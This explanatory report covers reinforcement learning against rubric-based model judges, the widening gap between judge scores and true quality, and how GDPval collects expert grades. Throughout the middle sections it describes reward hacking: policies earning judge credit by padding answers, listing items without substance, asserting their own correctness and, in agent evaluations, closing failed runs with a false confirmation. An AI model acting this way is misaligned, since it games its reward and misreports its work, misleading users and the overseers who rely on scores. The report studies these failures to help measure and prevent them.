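# Expert-graded work evaluations as a check on training against model judges

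## Judged rewards and the gap between score and quality

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further to make its answers useful, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and a saved copy of it from one point in training is called a checkpoint.

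For some tasks, a short script can compute the reward by checking a maths answer against the known solution or running a program's tests. Engineers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A legal memo, a care plan for a patient leaving hospital or a slide deck for a board has no answer key. Two good memos on the same question can differ in structure and emphasis, and a poor one may state the law correctly but omit the deadline the client needed to know. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) makes the general point that many versions of an open-ended output can be valid, some satisfy the request only in part, and a single pass-or-fail criterion cannot capture the differences.

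Professionals could grade such work, but a training run needs thousands of grades and cannot wait days for each batch. Developers therefore use another language model as the grader, called a model judge. Model judges are cheap. In a small demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent per output, with eight outputs for each of 32 prompts per step. An older method uses a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which one they would prefer. A reward from either source is a judged reward.

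Model judges now often grade output against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), technical reports on the Chinese model families Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 mention rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, but developers document these practices only partially.

### One training step with a rubric

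*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that several later teams have reused. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which a stronger language model wrote using a reference answer. Each criterion had a label, which the team converted to a weight of 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an output earns the points by avoiding the error.

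In one step the policy writes 16 outputs to the same prompt. The judge, GPT-4o-mini in their runs, marks every criterion as met or unmet for every output. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. The learning algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compares the outputs with each other. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, set it out, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

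An invented example with four care plans instead of sixteen:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every current medicine with its dose | 1.0 | met | met | unmet | met |
| Names the warning signs that call for a return to hospital | 1.0 | met | unmet | met | met |
| Gives a date for the follow-up visit | 0.7 | unmet | met | met | met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | met | met | met | unmet |
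| Avoids drugs that harm weak kidneys | 0.9 | met | met | unmet | met |
| **Reward** | | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| **Advantage** | | +0.47 | −0.04 | −1.57 | +1.15 |

The update pushes the policy towards plans like D and A and away from C, though no nurse or doctor has read any of them. Suppose plan C lists only three of the patient's five medicines, but the judge is lenient and marks the first criterion as met. Plan C's reward rises from 0.51 to 0.77, and it overtakes plan B, which lists all five. One such error hardly matters, but if the judge makes it every time, it rewards incomplete lists at every step and the policy will learn to write them.

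The formula for the rubric score varies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives undesirable properties a negative weight and credits an output for avoiding them, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) subtracts points for negative criteria and divides by the positive weights only, so a bad output can score below zero. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, but that score is harder to inspect. Rubric scores from laboratories that use different formulas are therefore not directly comparable.

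### Proxy score, gold measure and gap

The judged reward stands in for something nobody can compute, namely how good the work is. The score that training optimizes is the proxy score. The gold measure is the best available estimate of real quality, and developers have to keep it out of training, since otherwise it becomes one more proxy. The proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold measure on the same outputs. With P(t) for the proxy score at checkpoint t and Q(t) for the gold measure,

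G(t) = P(t) − Q(t)

and the widening since a baseline checkpoint, say the start of training, is

ΔG(t) = G(t) − G(0) = [P(t) − P(0)] − [Q(t) − Q(0)].

So the widening is the proxy's gain less the gold measure's gain.

The size of the gap at any one checkpoint is not very informative, because judges differ in severity. Suppose a judge always scores work 20 points higher than a panel of experts does. If the experts' score rises from 40 to 55 during training, the judge's rises from 60 to 75, so the gap stays at 20 and ΔG is zero. More generally, let q(t) be true quality, and let the judge add a constant b to it and the gold measure a constant c. Then G(t) = b − c at every checkpoint, so a fixed bias in either measure has no effect on ΔG. If the experts had instead given 42 at the later checkpoint, the gap would have been 33, and a fixed bias could not explain the extra 13 points. Yang and colleagues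 base their test on this reasoning and do not interpret the gap's absolute size.

The argument holds only while the biases stay constant. If a judge favors long answers, its bias grows as the policy learns to write longer ones, and the check should catch that. But the gold measure can drift too, if its graders increasingly penalize some harmless habit of the policy, and ΔG alone does not separate the two kinds of drift. Yang and colleagues concede this about their own gold measure, a stronger language model, and look for corroborating evidence in which criteria the training judge over-credits. The gap can also widen simply because the score exaggerates real progress. If a judge awards 1.3 points for every point of real improvement, the gap grows by 0.3 each time the work gets one point better. The gap therefore has to be read next to the gold curve. If it widens while Q is still rising, the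 score overstates progress, but if it widens while Q is flat or falling, the policy has entered overoptimization, meaning that training has passed the point at which a higher proxy score still brings higher quality.

### The measured curve

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave early evidence that quality can fall while a score keeps rising. It optimized policies to different degrees against one reward model and had human labelers compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

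Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted a formula to this gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed many precise measurements of small differences, and human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold measure in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The team used 90% of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

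They tracked how far optimization had moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, draw outputs from the optimized policy, take for each the logarithm of how many times more probable the optimized policy makes it than the starting policy did, and average. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root,

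d = √KL(optimized policy ‖ starting policy).

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy itself stays as it is: it writes n outputs and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The divergence then follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n with natural logarithms. The other way was reinforcement learning. The gold score R, which they set to zero for the starting policy, followed

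- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α is how fast real quality improves at first and β is how strongly overoptimization bites.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d* = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, and the gain falls back to zero at 2d*. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of βd*, and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7d*.

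This best-of-n example uses α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not fitted values, and assumes the proxy score rises linearly by 1.2 per unit of d. Gao and colleagues found the proxy's rise roughly linear, though a straight line fitted it poorly.

| d | Outputs sampled (n) | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
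| 2 | about 150 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 4.8 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, but the gap grows from the first row on. A growing gap can therefore serve as an early warning, though it does not prove that quality has already dropped. The gold score is also the same at d = 1 and d = 4, so someone who graded only the last set of outputs could not tell whether the policy was still improving or well past its peak.

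Gao and colleagues trace the gap to two effects. First, part of any high proxy score is luck. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and the noise has a fifth of the variance of quality, then each extra point of proxy score brings only 0.83 points of quality, which is the ratio of the two starting slopes in the table. This effect slows the rise in the gold score but can never make it fall. They believe the fall comes mostly from the second effect, which is that the reward model has to score outputs unlike those it learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout its training data, so the model keeps rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

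With reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5 put the peak at d ≈ 2.7 and the return to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to about 4.5, some 65% further out, so a modest error in β leads to a poor forecast of when to stop. Reinforcement learning also reaches large d more easily than best-of-n does. Going from d = 2.5 to d = 3 by sampling takes about sixteen times as many outputs, whereas in Gao and colleagues' training runs KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run continues past the peak unless someone stops it. A KL penalty did not help in their setting because it only halted the policy earlier on the same curve, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

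The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For other methods, the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. The reinforcement-learning formula, which includes a logarithm, fitted those results well, but a plain quadratic in d did about as well.

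Training the proxy on more data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best attainable gold score grows about as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though log M itself fitted nearly as well. If the attainable gain is proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies it by only about 1.4. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

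In all three studies, the gold measure was itself a model. That was a sensible way to learn the shape of the curve, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup cannot measure the difference between the gold labels and what people want, and that their reward models may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a human judge. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for policies that could.

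The evidence from human judges concerns summaries of Reddit posts, which a labeler can compare in minutes. A legal memo or a care plan may take a professional most of a day to produce, and judging it well takes someone who could have produced it. Researchers who trained against rubric judges in 2026 used stronger language models as the gold measure, while in OpenAI's GDPval, working professionals compare a model's work with a colleague's. Who or what can serve as the gold measure for a day of professional work?

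## What happens to quality when a model is trained against a rubric judge

In 2026, two research teams tracked quality throughout rubric training runs, and both found that the training judge's score kept rising after the gold score stopped. At least one person worked on both studies, and both studies drew their rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics, and used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge. The later study is therefore closer to a repetition with variations than an independent confirmation.

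### Two judges, one set of outputs

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained the model once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and changed nothing else. They chose the judges by comparing candidates' verdicts on each criterion with those of a reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its errors tended to be lenient. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 20% of all criteria and wrongly refused it on only 4%.

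The panel had no part in the reward. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel both graded the policy's outputs on the same 300 test prompts with the same rubrics, so any difference between the two scores came from the judge. The team tracked this difference with an exploitation rate, which is the share, by rubric weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the judge marks it as met now but marked it as unmet 25 steps earlier. If the judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 78 of them, the rate is 39%.

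In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of new credits that went to criteria no panel member thought the output had met rose from that level at the first check to 65% towards the end. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medical runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate rose similarly under the weak judge, starting near 39% and increasing by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger policies higher scores.

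The rate probably understates the problem because it counts only unanimous rejections, but random judge errors may also inflate it. Any judge makes some of these errors, so a few criteria flip from unmet to met at every check whatever the policy does. Once real gains become rare, these flips make up a larger share of the new credits, and the rate rises even if the policy has learned no new way to exploit the judge. The strong-judge runs are some evidence that random errors aren't the whole explanation, since their gains also slowed late in training and the rate did not climb. Still, the scores themselves are better evidence than the rate.

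The team also tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. GPT-4.1 did the grading. On a scale of 0 to 100, the medical runs went as follows:

| Training step | Panel's score, weak training judge | HealthBench, weak training judge | HealthBench, strong training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
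| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost 1.5 of the 7.8 points it had gained. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter of the gain, but by the scores they list it is about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then held steady. In every run, the training judge's score was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before it, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop. The team also used the policy's own output probabilities to derive a stopping signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge.

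The decline in the table is small, and the policy trained under the weak judge still finished 11 points above its starting point in the panel's evaluation. On these measures, the second half of the run was slightly harmful, but the run as a whole was worth doing.

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs. GPT-5.4 described each error in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

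- In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the output satisfied only some of them. An example would be a care plan that lists the patient's medicines without the doses the criterion also asks for.
- In 35% the judge treated something as stated when the output only implied it, or credited a recommendation that lacked the required reason.
- In 29% the output was on the right topic but did not make the claim that the criterion required, as when a plan mentions follow-up care in general and the criterion asks for a date.

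The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, with nearly the same mix of error types. The team concludes that these are general weaknesses of rubric grading. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 was on the panel whose verdicts defined the errors, and it also wrote the error descriptions.

### The same curve on unfamiliar tasks

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them every 20 steps on prompts and criteria that did not occur in training. The test prompts were the 1,000 in HealthBench's hard split for the medical runs and 368 from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, for the science runs. Two judges graded each answer. GPT-4o-mini served as the proxy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, served as the gold measure. Because of that price difference, developers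 train against the cheaper judge and can afford the better one only occasionally.

For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical tasks, the gold and proxy scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28%, three points below its peak. So at least 12 of those 15 added points came from the proxy score rising without a matching gain in the gold score, and at most three came from the work getting worse.

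In science the gold score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Late in that run, every output reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. At step 600 the training judge credited 90% of the criteria and the gold judge credited 46%. The training judge rejected a criterion that the gold judge accepted in only 0.1% of cases, so simple noise can't explain the gap. Over the last 200 steps, the reward on the training prompts averaged 95% in science and 98% in medicine.

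The smaller policies also peaked and then declined, but their peaks were lower. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. Dropping 30% to 50% of the rubric worked best. The method raised late gold scores by up to 7 points but did not prevent the decline. Nearly all the results from Yang and colleagues and from Mahmoud and colleagues rest on a single training run per setting, so neither study shows how much the curves would vary between runs.

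### Judge error and rubric omission

A gold judge that applies a rubric can catch a wrong credit, but it cannot mark an output down for a fault that the rubric never mentions. It helps to split the proxy–gold gap in two. With P and Q again for the proxy score and the gold measure, let R be the score that a faultless judge would give with the same rubric. Then

P − Q = (P − R) + (R − Q).

Judge error, P − R, is the credit the training judge gives by misapplying the rubric. Rubric omission, R − Q, is the difference between satisfying the rubric and doing good work. A better judge reduces judge error but not rubric omission.

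Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric omission in the medical run with the strong judge, where judge error was lowest. On 500 prompts, their three panel models compared answers from the base model, before rubric training, with answers from the trained model at the end of it. They did this once with the rubric and once without it, rating each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel's majority chose the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it.

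After training, completeness ratings rose from 4.6 to 5.6, while factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. Answers nearly tripled in length. The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% to errors and content it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but it is nearly impossible for them to list every way it can mislead. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on things to avoid, and the panel contradicted itself in this way on 33% of untied prompts there, compared with 70% here. This is consistent with the weighting being the cause, but the prompts also differ, and Mahmoud and colleagues claim only a correlation.

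The instructions to the rubric-free judges weaken this result a little. The researchers told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained policy had learned to write long lists with errors. Many doctors would agree with that instruction, but a different one might have changed the 78.4%.

A nurse who reads a whole care plan and decides whether she would give it to the patient is estimating Q directly. Judge error and rubric omission both widen the gap between her grade and the training score, and she can see omissions that a grader bound to the rubric cannot. To tell which of the two is at work, the developer also needs her to fill in the rubric herself, which gives an estimate of R. If she ticks far fewer criteria than the judge did, the judge is at fault. If she ticks most of them but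 still would not use the plan, the rubric is at fault.

The source of rubric omission is disputed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of it to the weighted sum rather than to the criteria. In its medical experiment, a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters trained for 300 steps on RubricHub prompts. The policy's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so whether the policy appeared to have improved depended only on the choice of criteria.

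The researchers argue that a weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy points. Before training, they tested this by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. After training, the policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

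The team then changed only the way the criteria were combined. When the judge read the same checklist and gave one overall score, the result on the physicians' criteria was 36.7 instead of 26.0. Halving the permitted length, which made answers 42% shorter, raised it only to 27.1. So the weighted sum matters, and length is mostly a symptom. But 36.7 is still 17 points below the untrained model, which is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave out important faults. Yang and colleagues saw real improvement on medical tasks for more than 200 steps, whereas here the score on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50. How early a check has to come evidently depends on what it measures.

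### Runs in which quality held up

The gap does not always appear. The two judges' scores stayed close in the strong-judge runs, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on the same weighted sum that did such damage in medicine improved creative and practical writing. The score on criteria outside the training rubrics rose by 16 points, and two rubric-free judges from different model families preferred the trained policy in nearly every comparison. The paper tentatively suggests that a policy trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

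*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports small gains from rubric training, confirmed by two judges without access to the rubric. In one setting, the score from one of these judges rose from 0.637 to 0.648 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both judges had a reference answer, which makes padding easier to spot than it would be in a legal memo with no reference. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge and saw no exploitation of them in two of eight settings.

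A policy exploits a judge when it can find an easier way to earn credit than doing good work. Whether it can find one depends on the combination of judge, rubric and kind of task. Easy credit was plentiful in medicine with machine-written checklists, but it seems to have been scarce in writing. These results don't show which case applies to legal memos or financial models, so a developer who trains on those tasks has to measure it.

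### Small policies and model graders

Nearly all the evidence above comes from policies with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the best models that laboratories release. Within this range, the gap did not grow with policy size. In the last 200 steps of the medical runs by Yang and colleagues, it averaged 50 points for the smallest policy, 47 for the middle one and 40 for the largest. This trend may not hold for larger models. A more capable policy may do better work under the same judge, but it may also exploit errors that the training judge and the gold judge share, in which case neither score would reveal the problem.

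The tasks were also small. The policy answered each question in one piece of text, whereas much professional work involves files, tools and several hours of steps. Judges that read an AI agent's log to decide whether it completed its task tend to credit failed runs that end with a polished confirmation (*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, 2026). For example, the agent's closing message may confirm a booking that returned an error. This evidence comes from evaluation, not training, so it does not show how fast a policy would learn to write such messages.

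Policies trained against rubrics have learned something similar, though. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge could give high scores to outputs that included claims of being correct, and those scores fell when the outputs were regraded with a prompt that required the judge to quote supporting text. Late in one run, all eight outputs received full rubric credit on 41% of the prompts. When every output in a group has the same score, the rubric gives the policy no direction, even though the outputs may still differ a great deal in quality.

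The more serious limit is that in both main studies the gold measure is another language model. A sceptic could suspect that the falling gold curves reflect the tastes of Claude or GPT and not a loss of quality. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, offers a partial answer, because there the gold measure is the correct solution to a school maths problem. The policies were tiny, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges saw neither a rubric nor the correct answer. Three of the runs with the smaller policy, tested on 200 held-out problems, went like this:

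| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted, step 0 → 150 | Answers that were correct, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judge accepted one answer in which the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then added them up to 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by about five points, so the training method could improve that policy when the reward was accurate. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain with either reward. A judge's score can therefore diverge from correctness even when correctness is determined without a second model. The maths problems can't show how large this gap is in professional work, where an answer can be partly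 right.

Human graders have checked the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues only in a limited way. The team compared the models with experts on about 3,200 verdicts each in medicine and science, using a score out of 100 that weights "met" and "unmet" verdicts equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. By the experts' standard, the panel was no better than the strong judge it was supposed to check, and some of the close agreement between the two may come from opinions that models share. The test also used outputs from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it does not show how well the panel grades a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

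A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs is a poor guide to how it performs on outputs that change during training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasons before its verdict and one that answers at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold model on a fixed set of story pairs. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model gave higher ratings to policies trained with the judges that answered at once. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating, computed from pairwise wins as in chess, peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes, and Raychev and colleagues state that their ranking depends on that model. Policies don't train directly against a gold judge, so its errors should do less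 harm than a training judge's, but a gold judge that scores well on ordinary outputs may still be inaccurate on outputs that training has changed.

In the science runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two strong models without access to the rubric disagreed sharply when they compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90%. A developer using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the gold measure would have continued training, and one using GPT-5.6-luna would have stopped.

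## How GDPval and similar evaluations collect expert grades

People who do the work for a living can replace a model as the gold measure. OpenAI published a detailed procedure for collecting their grades with GDPval, a September 2025 benchmark named after gross domestic product. Its original purpose was economic. Figures on adoption and productivity can lag years behind what a technology can do, so Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) set out to measure ability directly. They applied the procedure to finished models, but a developer could also apply it to checkpoints of a policy in training.

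### From occupations to tasks

GDPval draws its occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including finance, government, health care and manufacturing. Within each sector, it selects the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o classified each task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupation database, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by each task's relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. GDPval excludes work that depends heavily on unwritten know-how, proprietary software or conversations with other people.

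OpenAI then recruited professionals from these occupations. Applicants needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten were accepted to contribute tasks. Those recruited had 14 years' experience on average. Each task has a request and a deliverable, which is the finished product that a professional made in response. About two thirds of the requests come with reference files. There are 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all.

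Every task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. OpenAI's models first screened submissions for problems such as missing files or work that was too simple, and the professionals could overrule them. A generalist then checked the task against the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A third reviewer sent comments back until the task met the standard.

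OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation. It calls them the gold subset, a name unrelated to the gold measure in this report. Half of the tasks take a professional five hours or less, but a few take much longer, up to 100 hours, and raise the average to 9.5. The expert verdicts in the paper come from these 220 tasks. A developer who trains a policy on one kind of work, such as legal memos, will therefore find only five public tasks for the relevant occupation and will probably have to commission more.

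The professionals rated 89% of the public requests as well specified. Clear requests improve grading, because otherwise the grade depends partly on the grader's guess about what the client wanted. But they also make the tasks easier than the jobs behind them. When the team cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A policy could therefore keep its score on fully specified tasks while getting worse at working out what a client needs from a vague request.

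### One task from request to verdict

This invented example follows GDPval's steps. A hospital nurse writes a request for a care plan for a patient going home after heart failure. She attaches the chart, the medication list, the discharge notes and the plan she wrote herself, and reports that the work took four hours. Another nurse notices that the medication list has no doses, so nobody could complete the plan from these files. The first nurse adds the doses, and after further review the task enters the set.

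The model under test receives the request and the files and writes a care plan in three separate attempts, because its outputs vary. For each of the three plans, three other nurses receive the request, the files and two unlabeled documents, the model's plan and the author's. Each nurse picks the better plan or calls a tie, and writes down her reasons. In GDPval, each comparison took over an hour on average.

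The verdict becomes a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the nine verdicts are these:

| | First grader | Second grader | Third grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first plan | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model's second plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's third plan | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With W wins and T ties in N comparisons, there are three ways to sum up:

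- win rate = W / N = 3/9, or 33%
- win-or-tie rate = (W + T) / N = 5/9, or 56%
- average verdict = (W + T/2) / N = 4/9, or 44%

On the full public set, N is 220 tasks × 3 outputs × 3 graders, which makes 1,980 comparisons for each model.

The score doesn't show why a deliverable lost. The second plan scores 0 whether it lost on its layout or because it recommended a drug that harms weak kidneys. The experts' written justifications give some of the reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped them and found that the Claude, Gemini and Grok models lost most often by failing to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. They also had additional experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but about 29% of ratings were for work unfit for use, including roughly 3% for work that would be catastrophic in real life. A developer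 watching for overoptimization might learn more from these reasons than from the rate. An increase in complaints about padding or unsupported claims from one checkpoint to the next would suggest what the policy has learned to exploit.

GDPval's graders do not fill in a rubric, so a developer who copies the procedure unchanged cannot separate judge error from rubric omission.

### Conditions that have to stay fixed

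GDPval's grading was only partly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left style and content alone, so graders may have recognized some of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognizes a machine's work and dislikes it will mark it down. When a developer compares two checkpoints, that penalty cancels out if it stays the same, but not if training makes the style easier to recognize.

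The prompt, the tools and the reasoning effort also affect the grades. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced had stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to turn its documents into images, look at them and fix what was wrong. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points without further training. A developer who changes the prompt between checkpoints could mistake such a gain for an effect of training, or miss a real drop of the same size.

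The professional's deliverable is one person's work and may have faults, but it stays the same at every checkpoint. The team suggests replacing it with stronger model outputs as models improve, so that scores never reach the maximum. That would keep the evaluation usable, but earlier and later scores would no longer be comparable, because a 50% win rate against a stronger opponent is a different result from 50% against a nurse.

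### Ties in the headline figure

OpenAI usually reports the win-or-tie rate. The appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives enough detail to show what that choice does. The shares of ties and losses here follow by subtraction:

| Share of comparisons | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | +14.3 |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | +17.8 |
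| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | −32.1 |
| **Wins or ties** | 38.8% | 70.9% | +32.1 |

More than half of the rise in the headline figure came from ties. The simplest explanation is that the newer model's work was so close in quality to the professional's that graders often couldn't choose between them. But some losses could also have become ties without any improvement in the work if graders had become more willing to call a tie, for instance because their instructions had changed. The growth in clear wins suggests that much of the progress was real. OpenAI also lists a "no ties" score of 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, about what half credit for each tie would give.

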